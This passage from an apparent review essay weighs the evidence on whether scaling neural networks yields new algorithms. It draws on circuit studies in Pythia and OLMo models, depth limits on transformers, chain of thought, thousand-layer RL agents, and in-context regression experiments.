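Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found much more continuity. They looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points over 300 billion tokens of training. The four tasks were choosing a pronoun that fits a name, making a verb agree with its subject, giving a plausible end year for a war that began in 1732, and supplying the final word of a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

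Tigges and colleagues examined the algorithm most closely for the sentence about John and Mary, where the answer is Mary. In the model with 160 million parameters, some heads detect that John has already appeared, and others use this to steer attention away from John. A third group copies the remaining name to the end of the sentence, and a fourth lowers the score of the repeated name. The researchers then measured how much each step relied on the one before. They disrupted one group of heads so that the change could reach the answer only through the next group, and compared the effect with that of disrupting all of the next group's inputs.

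In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the groups they had identified generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and for more than 70 per cent at the final step. They left out the 70-million-parameter model because it never learned the task. The main difference was that the larger models also used heads that detect repeated words directly, which the 160-million-parameter model did not use. This is good evidence that the larger models kept the small model's procedure, but weaker evidence that they added nothing to it, because the measure starts from the small model's steps and in some cases up to half of the effect could come from other parts of the network.

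The larger models did tend to use more components in their circuits, with a correlation between model size and number of components of 0.6 to 0.9 across the four tasks. But circuits can shrink as a share of the network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that on another task, a circuit kept 29 to 32 per cent of the connections in the smallest Pythia model but only about 3 per cent in one with 1.4 billion parameters. A circuit can grow and still take up a smaller share, because a larger network has far more connections in total. The smallest model was also bad at that task, so its circuit may be a poor baseline.

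A model can use more attention heads for a task without adding steps to its procedure. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head that copied names stopped doing so after about 30 billion training tokens, but the model kept solving the task by the same steps. Many heads may do the same job, and a larger network can have more heads doing it, which would make the procedure more reliable without changing it.

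The larger models also didn't necessarily learn the tasks sooner. Heads that copy names appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens at every size that learned the task. Models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned to complete the John and Mary sentences more slowly than some smaller ones. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied a simpler component, heads that attend to the previous token, in 36 Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. These heads emerged after roughly 2 billion tokens at every size, but somewhat earlier in the larger models, where they also became more sharply focused. Trott measured only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to the answers. Within that limit, the pattern matches what de-noising would look like inside a network.

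The choice of tasks limits what the Pythia results can show. Tigges and colleagues picked tasks that small models can do so that they would have circuits to compare. This excluded the tasks for which a larger model is most likely to have a new procedure. They also thought it "very possible" that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions, would show different trends. Their results contradict the idea that every increase in size brings a new algorithm for every task, but neither Ruthenis's argument nor Cannell's depends on that idea.

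### Different procedures at the same size

Networks of the same size can also use different procedures. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to follow a row of three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements. Some models combined neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combined the results, and so on. Each stage can double the number of rearrangements covered, so seven stages can cover all 100. The researchers found no evidence that the models updated the order after each rearrangement.

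Other models began with a shortcut. Any rearrangement is equivalent to either an even or an odd number of swaps between two objects, and a model can work out whether the total is even or odd without tracking the objects. With three objects, this rules out three of the six possible orders. The model then chooses among the rest with a less reliable version of the pairwise method. Models with the shortcut usually did worse on sequences longer than those they had trained on. On these sequences, unlike the other models, they could still get the odd-or-even part right when they got the order wrong. Because the two methods fail in different ways, they qualify as different algorithms.

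Size had little influence on which method a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods. Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text tended to learn the pairwise method, while those trained from scratch tended to learn the shortcut. Sometimes the order of the training examples alone determined the method. A researcher who compared one small model with one large one could easily have found a different algorithm in each and wrongly attributed the difference to scale.

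*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reports that models with about a billion active parameters rely on different attention heads even for the John and Mary sentences. Xu disabled groups of heads in three models with different designs or training data. In Pythia, the heads that attend to the previous token mattered most, and disabling them cut accuracy from 90% to 8%. In OLMo, disabling the same kind of head slightly improved accuracy, and the heads that attend to the repeated name mattered most. In OLMoE, the most important heads were those that attend to the name the model should give.

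Some of Xu's results conflict with the Pythia study. Xu found that disabling the heads that look most like name-copiers in Pythia made the model slightly better, whereas Tigges and colleagues found that such heads contribute substantially to its answers. The results may differ because Xu chose heads by where they direct their attention, while Tigges and colleagues also required that disrupting a head make the answer worse. Showing that a group of heads is important also doesn't show its place in the procedure, since disabling heads that provide basic information about word order could ruin the answer whatever the later steps were. Xu's results are therefore better evidence that the three models depend on different parts than that they follow three different algorithms. They are still a good reason to compare models of different sizes within one family.

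### Geometry at 8 and 70 billion parameters

Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, claims that scale "restructures" reasoning in some subjects. Anderson recorded the activity of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, as they answered questions step by step, and counted how many independent directions were needed to describe 95 per cent of the variation in that activity. For legal questions, the number fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger. For mathematics it was 501 in both, and for science it barely changed, from 237 to 235. Activity on programming problems separated into clearer clusters in the larger model, which Anderson takes as a sign of distinct strategies.

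A change in the geometry of a model's representations is much weaker evidence of a new algorithm than an identified procedure is. Two networks can follow the same steps but represent their intermediate results in different shapes, or produce similar shapes by different steps. The geometry of modular addition was informative because researchers connected it to a formula that predicted the network's scores. Even there, they disagreed about whether the clock and the pizza were one algorithm or two. Anderson has no such formula for legal reasoning and does not predict which cases the larger model should newly get right. Anderson also acknowledges that the larger model may only encode the same information more efficiently.

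The count of directions describes how the model represents a set of questions, not how it reasons about them. Anderson calculated it from the activity at the last token of each question, before the model had written any of its answer. Other measures in the paper cover the path from question to answer, and on legal questions these paths pointed in more similar directions in the larger model. This could be because the larger model reasons differently, but it could also be because it settles on an answer format sooner.

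The paper reports the same two values for law in the smaller model and for mathematics in both models. One is 501, although the larger model has twice as many dimensions. The other is a ratio of 9.82 between the variation across questions and the variation within one answer. Such exact agreement between different subjects and networks suggests that the calculation hit a limit. If so, the measure could have missed a change in mathematics. Elsewhere the paper puts the ratio for law in the smaller model at about 1.1, which would remove most of the reported change in that ratio.

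The smaller model is from the Llama 3 release and the larger is from Llama 3.1, so the comparison also does not test scale alone. Anderson acknowledges that two sizes from one family cannot show whether a change is sudden or whether size caused it.

### Where nobody has looked

The answer depends on the task. Small models already succeed at grammar and copying names, and in the best comparison within one model family, larger models followed much the same steps using more parts. Nostalgebraist's account describes these tasks well. OLMo-2 models above some size do something different when comparing countries or learning invented labels from a prompt, which smaller ones trained on similar text do not do. The country result covers more model sizes, while the label result has better evidence about the mechanism. But in both cases, a network with fewer than a billion parameters has learned the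 task under other conditions.

There is almost no evidence about which algorithms models use for harder tasks. According to *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026), most research on circuits stops at around 8 billion parameters, because the analysis is expensive and often incomplete even at that size. The two OLMo-2 models that learned to compare countries are larger than that, as are the models behind many of the abilities that led people to suspect that scale adds something new. Small models also usually fail altogether on a long proof or a large program, so researchers have no working circuit to compare with the larger model's.

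Researchers could still look for parts of the procedure in a model that fails. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model may represent the areas of France and Brazil without using them to choose between the two countries. If patching in a representation of a larger area changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer but not the smaller model's, the larger model would have acquired a step that the smaller one lacks. If it changed both answers, but the smaller model's only slightly, the difference would look more like de-noising. OLMo-2's developers have published the models needed for this experiment.

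## Why would a larger network learn what a smaller one cannot?

In his exchange with Cannell, Ruthenis said that larger brains have room for more sophisticated algorithms. An artificial network can gain this room through width or depth. A wider network has more units in each layer, so it can represent more features of its input at once. The extra units can also help it learn rare tasks when common ones would use up a narrower network's capacity. A deeper network has more layers, which can let it run procedures that take too many sequential steps for a shallower one.

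### Competition for capacity

If the scaling law still holds with unlimited data, a small network can never reach the loss of a much larger one. Huang and colleagues use this argument only to motivate their later results, since power laws need not hold in the limit. The argument also doesn't show what the larger network has learned.

To find out, they analyzed a much simpler learner. It receives a list of random numbers and a label naming one of several tasks. Each task requires it to compute certain features, which are weighted sums of the numbers. Features vary in strength, which is how much representing a feature reduces the loss on its task. All the tasks share one layer of N units, which can represent at most N features.

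A feature lowers the loss only on examples of its own task, so its effect on the average loss also depends on how common that task is. Huang and colleagues call this effect the feature's utility:

utility = task frequency × feature strength

No two tasks share a feature in this setup, so the utilities add up. This leads to the theorem that a network of width N reaches its lowest average loss by keeping the N features with the highest utility, whichever tasks they belong to. The loss left on each task is the total strength of that task's features that the network dropped.

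Suppose, for example, that one task makes up 95 per cent of the examples and another makes up 5 per cent. In both, the features have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, or 1/j² for feature j. The units then go to the features in this order:

| Unit | Feature | Utility | Loss left on common task | Loss left on rare task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | common task, 1st | 0.950 | 39% | 100% |
| 2 | common task, 2nd | 0.238 | 24% | 100% |
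| 3 | common task, 3rd | 0.106 | 17% | 100% |
| 4 | common task, 4th | 0.059 | 13% | 100% |
| 5 | rare task, 1st | 0.050 | 13% | 39% |
| 6 | common task, 5th | 0.038 | 11% | 39% |

A network with four units learns nothing about the rare task, but adding a fifth removes most of the loss on it. This change isn't visible in the curve of average loss, because each added unit lowers the average by slightly less than the one before. The quantization model describes the same pattern, in which abrupt gains on rare skills add up to a smooth curve.

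More data does not help the network with four units while the rare task remains 5 per cent of the examples, but raising that share does. If the rare task made up a quarter of the examples, its strongest feature would have a utility of 0.25 and would get the second unit. At 0.5 per cent, the feature would get only the fifteenth unit. With these strengths, a task ten times rarer needs a network about three times as wide.

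The small network can also represent the rare task's main feature, which needs only one unit, and would learn it at once if it trained on nothing else. When Huang and colleagues write that a small network fails to learn a task, they mean that it does not learn the task from this mixture.

They tested the theorem in simulations by training networks of many widths on 32 tasks for 100,000 steps, and the loss on each task was close to what the utilities predicted. In a version where each task had only one feature, the task in position k became learnable at almost exactly width k. They also continued some runs to a million steps to check whether the narrow networks were merely slow. Those networks still did no better than the baseline on the tasks they had not learned by 100,000 steps.

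The order in which a network learns features depends on their strength as well as how common their tasks are. When Huang and colleagues gave the tasks different levels of complexity, a network sometimes learned a feature of a rarer task before a weaker feature of a more common one. The theorem still predicted the losses well, but it covers a linear network whose tasks have nothing in common. Real tasks overlap, so a language model may learn part of a rare task while it learns a common one.

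### Forgetting between sightings

The theorem describes the best network of a given width but not how training finds it. Training uses small batches of data, most of which contain few or no examples of a rare task. Huang and colleagues argue that in small networks, updates for common tasks overwrite what the network has learned from these examples before the next ones appear, an effect they call interference.

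The simplest case is a single unit that two tasks compete for. Its state can be described by an angle, with the unit serving only the common task at 0 degrees and only the rare task at 90. A rare example turns the unit slightly away from 0, and each common example turns it back. If a rare example leaves the unit at a small angle θ, then after G common examples the angle is about

θ × e^(−2ηG)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. With η = 0.01, about 14 per cent of the angle is left after 100 common examples and only 0.2 per cent after 300. The next rare example then has to start almost from scratch.

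A wider network avoids this in two ways. First, it learns the common tasks better, which weakens their updates because training changes a network only where it still makes errors. Huang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the size of these updates that is proportional to the square root of the loss left on the common tasks, so the limit halves when that loss falls to a quarter. Second, a wider network can hold enough common features that the least useful of them has a lower utility than the rare feature. In the example with two tasks, the fourth common feature has a utility of 0.059 and would push out the rare feature, which has a utility of 0.050, but the fifth has a utility of 0.038 and would not.

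To test the effect of forgetting, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for a number of steps and then gave the network all the missed examples in one batch. This changed only the gap between rare examples, not their total number. Narrow networks learned some of the rare task from each batch but forgot it before the next. Wide networks retained most of it and improved over successive batches. Longer gaps reduced how much of the rare task every network knew at the end, but they affected narrow networks much more. The theorem by itself would not predict this, since it accounts for how often a task appears but not when.

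### Rare tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on as many as 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. All the models had 16 layers except the smallest, which had 8. The larger models had wider layers, so the experiment tests width rather than depth.

The researchers hid two invented tasks in the training text. They picked 100 tokens at random and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens were followed by a third that indicated whether the first number was smaller than the second. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" meant that the first number was smaller. In the modular addition task, the third token was the one whose number equalled the sum of the first two, modulo 100. Nothing in ordinary text could help a model with either task. Each task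 had 10,000 possible pairs, half of which never appeared in training.

The examples ranged in frequency from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. At the lowest frequency, a full run of about 50,000 batches contained only about 5,000 examples, so each training pair appeared once on average. The larger models learned rarer versions of the tasks than the smaller ones did. They also did well on pairs not in the training data, so they had not just memorised more examples. When Huang and colleagues kept the total number of comparison examples constant but spaced them further apart, the models learned the task less well, as the account based on forgetting predicts.

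When each batch contained 10 to 100 examples of the comparison task, models of all sizes with the same loss on ordinary text had about the same loss on the task. This agrees with Du and colleagues, who found that size affected test scores only by changing the loss. With one example per batch, however, a larger model did better on the task than a smaller one with the same loss on text. The smaller models fell behind one by one, and their loss on the task levelled off at different values. Loss on ordinary text is therefore a good guide to what a model has learned about common things, but it does not always reflect differences in what it has learned about rare ones. If comparisons of country size are rare in ordinary text, their rarity may also explain the size threshold in OLMo-2, though nobody has tested this.

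Huang and colleagues also looked for interference inside three of the models. They selected first-layer neurons that were important for the comparison task and worked out the direction in which training on the task would change them. They then measured how closely the updates from ordinary text matched that direction, on a scale from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). The average was 0.10 in the model with 20 million parameters, with large swings from batch to batch, and almost exactly 0 in the model with 1 billion.

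This shows that ordinary text disturbs these neurons more in the small model, but not that it erases what they have learned. An update that erased the task would have a negative value, and the small model's average was slightly positive. Unrelated directions also tend to be closer to perpendicular when there are more parameters, so a wider network would show less overlap by chance. This chance overlap may itself be what harms a small network, but the spacing experiments are more direct evidence of forgetting.

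### More features or a new procedure?

In the simple regression experiments, a wide network differs from a narrow one only in how many features it has. Both compute weighted sums by the same steps. By the standard used for people who learn to add, the wide network has gained knowledge rather than a new procedure. The theorem can therefore explain why larger networks learn more, but this explanation does not support Ruthenis's claim that they learn different algorithms.

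The modular addition experiment comes much closer to supporting it. A model that only stored the 5,000 training sums in a table would have to guess the others, and would get about 1 per cent of them right. Only the larger models, and only with frequent enough examples, showed grokking and solved sums they had never seen. Their internal activity also rose and fell periodically with the answer, a pattern characteristic of the angle method that Nanda and colleagues found in small networks. These models had therefore learned an algorithm qualitatively different from looking up sums in a table.

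Huang and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly for the comparison task. In a model that had learned the task, they found a single direction along which the model arranged the 100 tokens in order. When they replaced one token's position along that direction with another's, the model's answer changed as expected 96 per cent of the time, so the model was using the order to make its comparisons. For modular addition, they measured how strongly the periodic patterns appeared in the activity but did not intervene on them.

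The smaller models might have learned modular addition with more training. Training stopped after about 50,000 batches, and networks that grok can stay on a plateau for a very long time before they generalise. Narrow regression networks didn't catch up even in the million-step runs, but those networks had no general method to discover late. Small transformers can learn modular addition when they train on nothing else. This experiment is therefore good evidence that width can determine whether a network learns a new algorithm from a given mixture of data within a given amount of training. Huang and colleagues similarly suggest that showing a model more examples of a task may be a more efficient way to teach the task than making the model larger.

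### Why the number of layers matters

Some procedures are also out of reach because they take more steps in sequence than a smaller network's layers allow. A transformer can process all the words of its input at once, but each layer can use only the results from earlier layers. A network with wider layers can do more work in parallel, but it needs more layers to do more steps in sequence.

Combining 100 rearrangements in pairs, as some of Li and colleagues' models did, takes seven stages, and extra units don't reduce that number. Some tasks avoid this problem because order doesn't matter. For instance, a single layer can determine whether more than half the words in a text are nouns by averaging over all of them at once.

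*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) measures the sequential part of a task by its circuit depth. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest chain of elementary operations in which each operation depends on the one before it. The circuit depth of a task is the smallest depth of any circuit that performs it, however many operations the circuit runs in parallel.

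TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth, however long the input, and a number of operations that grows no faster than a power of the input's length. Each operation can take any number of inputs and can, for example, check whether most of them are 1. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. Their later paper, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), shows that this limit still holds if the network's width grows as any power of the input's length.

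Problems that appear to lie outside TC⁰ include keeping track of a changing state, as in a long series of rearrangements, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network of links. This assumes the standard conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than certain other classes of problems. If the conjecture is right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve these problems for inputs of every length, regardless of its training data or its width within that limit.

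### How many layers are enough?

A user rarely needs a method that works for inputs of every length, and the number of layers required for a particular length is modest. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed transformers that track a state by combining neighbouring steps in pairs. For an input of n symbols, the network needs

4 × log₂ n + 5 layers

with the logarithm rounded up to a whole number. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 symbols and 80 layers are enough for about 262,000. (Merrill and Sabharwal give the limits as 107 and 440,000, which omits the rounding.) These are guarantees that a suitable network exists, so a cleverer construction might go further with the same number of layers.

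They then tested what training finds in practice. They trained transformers on sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements of five objects, using the 60 rearrangements that are equivalent to an even number of swaps. After each one, the network had to name the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. They recorded the longest sequence on which a network was at least 95 per cent accurate, taking the best of several runs. The results fitted two simple formulas:

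layers = 4.8 × log₂(length) − 15.8, for networks of width 512

length = 7.2 × log₂(width) − 41.7, for networks with six layers

By these formulas, a network with 6 layers and a width of 512 can follow about 23 rearrangements. Doubling the width to 1,024 roughly quadruples the number of parameters in the layers and raises the limit to about 30. Increasing the number of layers to 24 instead also roughly quadruples the parameters, but it raises the limit to about 313. If the second formula held far beyond the tested widths, a six-layer network would need a width of more than 500 trillion to match that.

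How much a network benefits from being larger therefore depends heavily on its shape. Two networks with the same number of parameters can differ more than tenfold in how many steps they can follow. A scaling law based only on parameter count cannot show this difference.

*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proves a more exact result without relying on a conjecture, but for a narrower class of transformers. These transformers round most of their numbers to a fixed precision and receive no information about the symbols' positions. The task is to recognise strings made of a set number of alternating blocks of a's and b's, such as "aabbbab", which has four blocks. The theory predicts that a network with k layers can recognise strings of k + 2 blocks but not of k + 3.

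A single layer can compare how many a's and b's it has seen but is largely insensitive to their order. Yang and colleagues use this limit to prove that a network with too few layers cannot recognise the strings. If it could, they could remove its layers one at a time, starting with the first, while restricting the strings it has to handle. This would eventually leave a single layer that detects the order of the symbols, which is impossible.

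When they trained transformers on the task, most networks with the predicted number of layers did far better than networks with one layer fewer:

| Blocks | Layers needed in theory | Accuracy with one layer fewer | Accuracy with enough layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 22% | 100% |
| 6 | 4 | 37% | 100% |
| 8 | 6 | 75% | 95% |
| 10 | 8 | 77% | 96% |
| 12 | 10 | 27% | 62% |

This is the clearest case in which a larger network can run a procedure that a smaller one cannot. For four blocks, accuracy jumps from 22 to 100 per cent when the network gains one layer, and the theory explains why. In the harder cases, a network that is one layer short still gets many strings right, so a good score doesn't prove that a network has the exact procedure. Even with enough layers, training does not always find the procedure, as the result for 12 blocks shows.

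### Writing the steps down

A language model can get around the limit by writing out its intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so the next pass through the layers can start from the result of the previous one. A model with 32 layers that writes 100 tokens runs through its layers about 100 times in sequence.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a transformer gains from writing intermediate steps before it answers. If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can track any system with a fixed number of states. If it can grow as any power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These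 results assume slightly idealised transformers.

*Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey of such limits, describes another proof that a transformer of fixed size can run any program, given a suitable prompt and enough written steps. The proof gives some support to Cannell's comparison between a universal learner and a universal computer, but it doesn't show that training would find suitable parameters.

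*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested both the limit and the way around it on the same kind of rearrangement problem. Without written steps, networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers could follow about 8, 30 and 110 rearrangements, even though they were given the correct intermediate result at every position during training. Networks that wrote down each intermediate result solved problems of every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to about 1.7 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among 60 answers.

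Some failures in these experiments came from training rather than the limit on depth. When the networks wrote down only some of the intermediate results, such as every second one, they did no better than chance. Combining two more rearrangements with an earlier result takes only a few layers, so the network could in principle have done it. Training also failed to find the method for a different set of 60 operations, which a fixed number of layers can handle at any length. Networks without written steps got only a quarter of those answers right. A network may therefore lack a procedure because it has too few layers, or because training failed to find one that would fit.

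This distinction matters for interpreting He and colleagues' tests of Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which described the rearrangements in words. With only four rearrangements, the largest model gave the right answer 62 per cent of the time when it could reason in writing, but no model exceeded 3 per cent without written steps. A two-layer network trained on the task can follow eight rearrangements, so these much deeper models can't have failed at four because they ran out of layers. They did just as badly on the easier sets of operations. He and colleagues present the result as confirmation of their theory, but it is more likely that the models' training never taught them to do this kind of problem without writing.

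Larger models do solve more ordinary problems without written steps. In an experiment by He and colleagues, four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters had their reasoning erased before they answered questions from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The models still solved between 13 and 33 per cent of the problems, and the largest model solved the most. Erasing the reasoning lowered every model's score by 52 to 60 percentage points, with no clear trend by size. However, the largest model came from a different series. The models had also been trained to answer after reasoning, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that largely avoids this problem, because researchers trained a model with 6 billion parameters to answer directly. It scored 5.2 per cent on a set of school maths problems,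 compared with 20.6 per cent when it wrote out its steps.

When a model can write down its work, its number of layers no longer limits the total number of steps it can take. A small model that writes a long solution can carry out more steps than a large one that answers immediately. The number of layers still limits how much the model can compute between one token and the next, and the model still has to learn which steps to write. It can learn this through reinforcement learning on reasoning.

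### Do deep language models use their layers?

The proofs show what extra layers make possible, but language models may not use them that way. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) finds evidence that deeper models spread the same kind of computation over more layers, in smaller steps, rather than building more complex computations on top of earlier ones. The later half of the layers mostly refines the model's estimate of the next token and contributes few results that other layers build on.

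This fits nostalgebraist's idea that scale mostly de-noises the abilities of small models. It is also consistent with the experiments on rearrangements, because those networks could reduce their loss only by following long sequences. Predicting the next word in ordinary text rarely requires that. A language model with 80 layers may have room for a procedure with many sequential steps, but learning one might do little to reduce its loss on its training data.

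### Agents with a thousand layers

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, found much larger effects of depth outside language. They used reinforcement learning to train agents to steer simulated robots towards goals. Such agents usually use networks of two to five layers. They compared networks of 4 to 64 layers on ten tasks, and up to 1,024 layers on the hardest mazes.

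Wang and colleagues trained agents without demonstrations or rewards to guide them. Each agent had a critic and an actor. The critic learned to distinguish states that followed from a given state and action from states in unrelated attempts. The actor learned to choose actions that, according to the critic, would lead to the goal. Each agent's score was the number of time steps, out of 1,000 in an attempt, that it spent near its goal.

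| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, hard pushing task | 171 | 410 |
| Four-legged robot, U4 maze | 11 | 286 |
| Humanoid | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |

Scores often jumped at a particular depth, which varied by task, and the behaviour changed too. A humanoid with a 4-layer network fell or threw itself towards its goal, while one with 16 layers walked upright. In the U-shaped maze, where a wall stands between the humanoid and its goal, Wang and colleagues show a 64-layer agent struggling and collapsing, and a 256-layer agent vaulting over the wall. The 64-layer agents can't have collapsed on every attempt, since they scored far higher than the 4-layer ones.

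Extra width helped much less than extra depth. Wang and colleagues widened the 4-layer networks in steps from 256 units per layer to 2,048. On all three tasks where they made the comparison, a network with 8 layers of 256 units beat even the widest of these. The deeper network was more capable because of its shape, despite having far fewer parameters, the usual measure of scale. Wang and colleagues estimate that 4 layers of 2,048 units contain about 35 million parameters, while even 32 layers of 256 units contain only about 2 million.

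A network that walks where a smaller one falls could be using the same algorithm, with estimates that are now accurate enough to keep its balance. The maze in which a robot must first move away from its goal offers better evidence of different algorithms. Wang and colleagues mapped the critic's estimate of how promising each position was. The 4-layer critic gave high values to positions that were close to the goal in a straight line, even if a wall stood in the way. The 64-layer critic's values followed the route through the maze. Straight-line distance works as a heuristic in open space but fails behind walls, so the two critics succeed and fail in different places.

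Wang and colleagues also tested generalisation. They trained agents in a maze only on goals at most 3 units from the start, then gave them goals up to about 6 units away. Agents with 4 layers reached only the nearest of the new goals, while those with 64 layers sometimes reached the farthest, which suggests that the deeper agents could join short routes they had learned into a longer one. But this evidence is still limited to behaviour and the critic's outputs, because nobody has traced the computation inside these networks.

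It is also unclear whether the deeper agents succeed because they can compute in more sequential steps. The proofs about serial computation concern transformers, and these agents use simpler networks. The agents also choose a new action at every moment and can react to the result of the last one. Nobody has shown that walking requires more than four layers in principle. The deeper networks may be easier to train into good solutions, or may represent the maze more accurately for some other reason.

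An agent also creates its own training data. An agent that can walk sees parts of the maze that it would never reach if it kept falling over, so depth changes the data as well as the network. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience, collected by a third agent. When the third agent was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one, so depth helps even when the data are the same. Both learners did badly when the third agent was shallow, because its experience covered too little of the maze and the deep network could not make up for that.

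The benefit also depended on three design choices. Wang and colleagues used residual connections, which add the input of each group of layers to its output so that information and training signals can pass through a very deep network. They also rescaled the activity in each layer and replaced the units' usual response function with a smoother one. Added depth helped much less when they left out any of these. Even with all three, training became unstable at 1,024 layers, so they had to limit the actor to 512 layers while the critic kept all 1,024. Depth also increased training time, from about 3 hours with 4 layers to 134 hours with 1,024 in the U-shaped maze, so the comparison holds experience roughly constant but not compute.

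Other training methods gained little or nothing from depth. Two standard reinforcement learning methods, SAC and TD3, stopped improving at four layers and sometimes got worse with more. When Wang and colleagues trained their own kind of agent on a fixed set of recorded experience instead of letting it explore, going from 4 to 64 layers greatly reduced performance in two of three environments and slightly improved it in the third.

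## Is scale enough, or do data and training method decide?

The agents with up to a thousand layers gained from depth only with certain design choices and one kind of training, which counts against the claim that scale alone is enough. A more direct test keeps a network's size fixed and changes something else. If the learned algorithm also changes, something other than size determined it in that case.

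### Recalling a task or working it out

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, asked whether a model can do this for tasks it never met in training. They chose a task simple enough that they could calculate the best possible answers. Each prompt held up to 16 examples, and each example paired eight numbers, x, with a target

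y = w · x + noise

where w is a hidden list of eight weights. To get y, one multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results and adds a little random noise. All the examples in a prompt share the same w, which defines the task. The model has to predict the target for the next x.

In each training run, w came from a fixed set of tasks. Raventós and colleagues varied the size of this set between runs but kept the same eight-layer transformer and the same total of 128 million prompts. Each prompt had new numbers and noise, so the model trained on the same tasks repeatedly but never on the same prompt twice.

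A model can predict the target by recall. It compares the examples with every task in the stock and averages the known weights, counting those that fit best most heavily. Nothing does better on tasks from the stock. Alternatively, it can work out the weights from the examples with ridge regression, a standard statistical method:

estimate of w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X holds the example inputs, y holds their targets, σ² is the noise variance (0.25), and I is the identity matrix. This works for any task, including new ones.

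An example with one weight shows how recall differs from ridge regression. Suppose the stock contains only the weights 1 and 3, the true weight is 2.5, and the prompt gives y = 2.5 for x = 1 and y = 5 for x = 2. Recall gives 3, because 3 fits much better than 1, and more examples won't change that. Ridge regression gives 12.5/5.25, or about 2.4, and gets closer to 2.5 with more examples.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's errors matched those of recall, so it did very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, its answers moved closer to those of ridge regression. With 32,768 training tasks, it did about as well as ridge regression even on tasks far from any it had trained on.

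Raventós and colleagues then gave the network more prompts drawn from the same set of tasks. With between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, the extra data moved it towards recall and away from the general solution, ridge regression. With 32,768 or more, the extra data moved it towards ridge regression, although recall would have given a lower training loss. The threshold was the same whether they added the data through larger batches or more training steps. The effect of the amount of data, which counts as scale, therefore depended on how many different tasks the data covered.

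A larger network can also make the general solution harder to reach. For a network with four layers and half the width, the threshold lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making this network deeper or wider raised the threshold, though widening the eight-layer network had no effect. So with 8,192 tasks, further training moves the small network towards ridge regression and the large one towards recall. This may be because a larger network has room to store more tasks, but that is probably not the whole explanation, since the transformer also beat a blurred version of recall that Raventós and colleagues built to imitate a network that stores tasks imprecisely.

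Ruthenis argued that larger brains have room for more sophisticated algorithms. In this experiment the extra room can hold a bigger table.

### Is the general solution permanent?

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same switch in regression, in classification, and in a task where the model sees balls drawn from an urn and must estimate the mix of colours. In the urn task, recall means working out which training urn the balls came from, and the general solution means counting the colours seen so far. At intermediate diversity, networks first learned the general solution and later switched to recall.

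Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Training favours simple solutions, and recall relies on a table of tasks that becomes more complex with every task added. But recall predicts the training data better, and this advantage grows during training until it outweighs the extra complexity. Their formula, with only three adjustable numbers, predicted the networks' outputs very closely throughout training, including under conditions they had not used to fit it. It also predicts that the time before a network returns to recall grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

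This raises the possibility that every network would return to recall if it trained for long enough, and that those above the threshold had not trained long enough. When Raventós and colleagues trained their small networks four times as long, the threshold did not move. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesises a critical diversity above which a network never memorises, and supports this with memorisation times that appear to grow without limit near that point. All these runs were finite, so the question is still open. Either way, longer training can replace a general algorithm with a specialised one when there are too few tasks.

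The range of training tasks matters as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), the training tasks came from a region around one direction in the space of weights, and the test tasks lay almost opposite. Transformers succeeded on the test tasks once the training region extended about 120 degrees from its centre, whatever the number of weights. On an ordinary sphere, a region that wide covers three-quarters of the surface. Transformers trained on a narrower region learned a specialised solution that failed on distant tasks.

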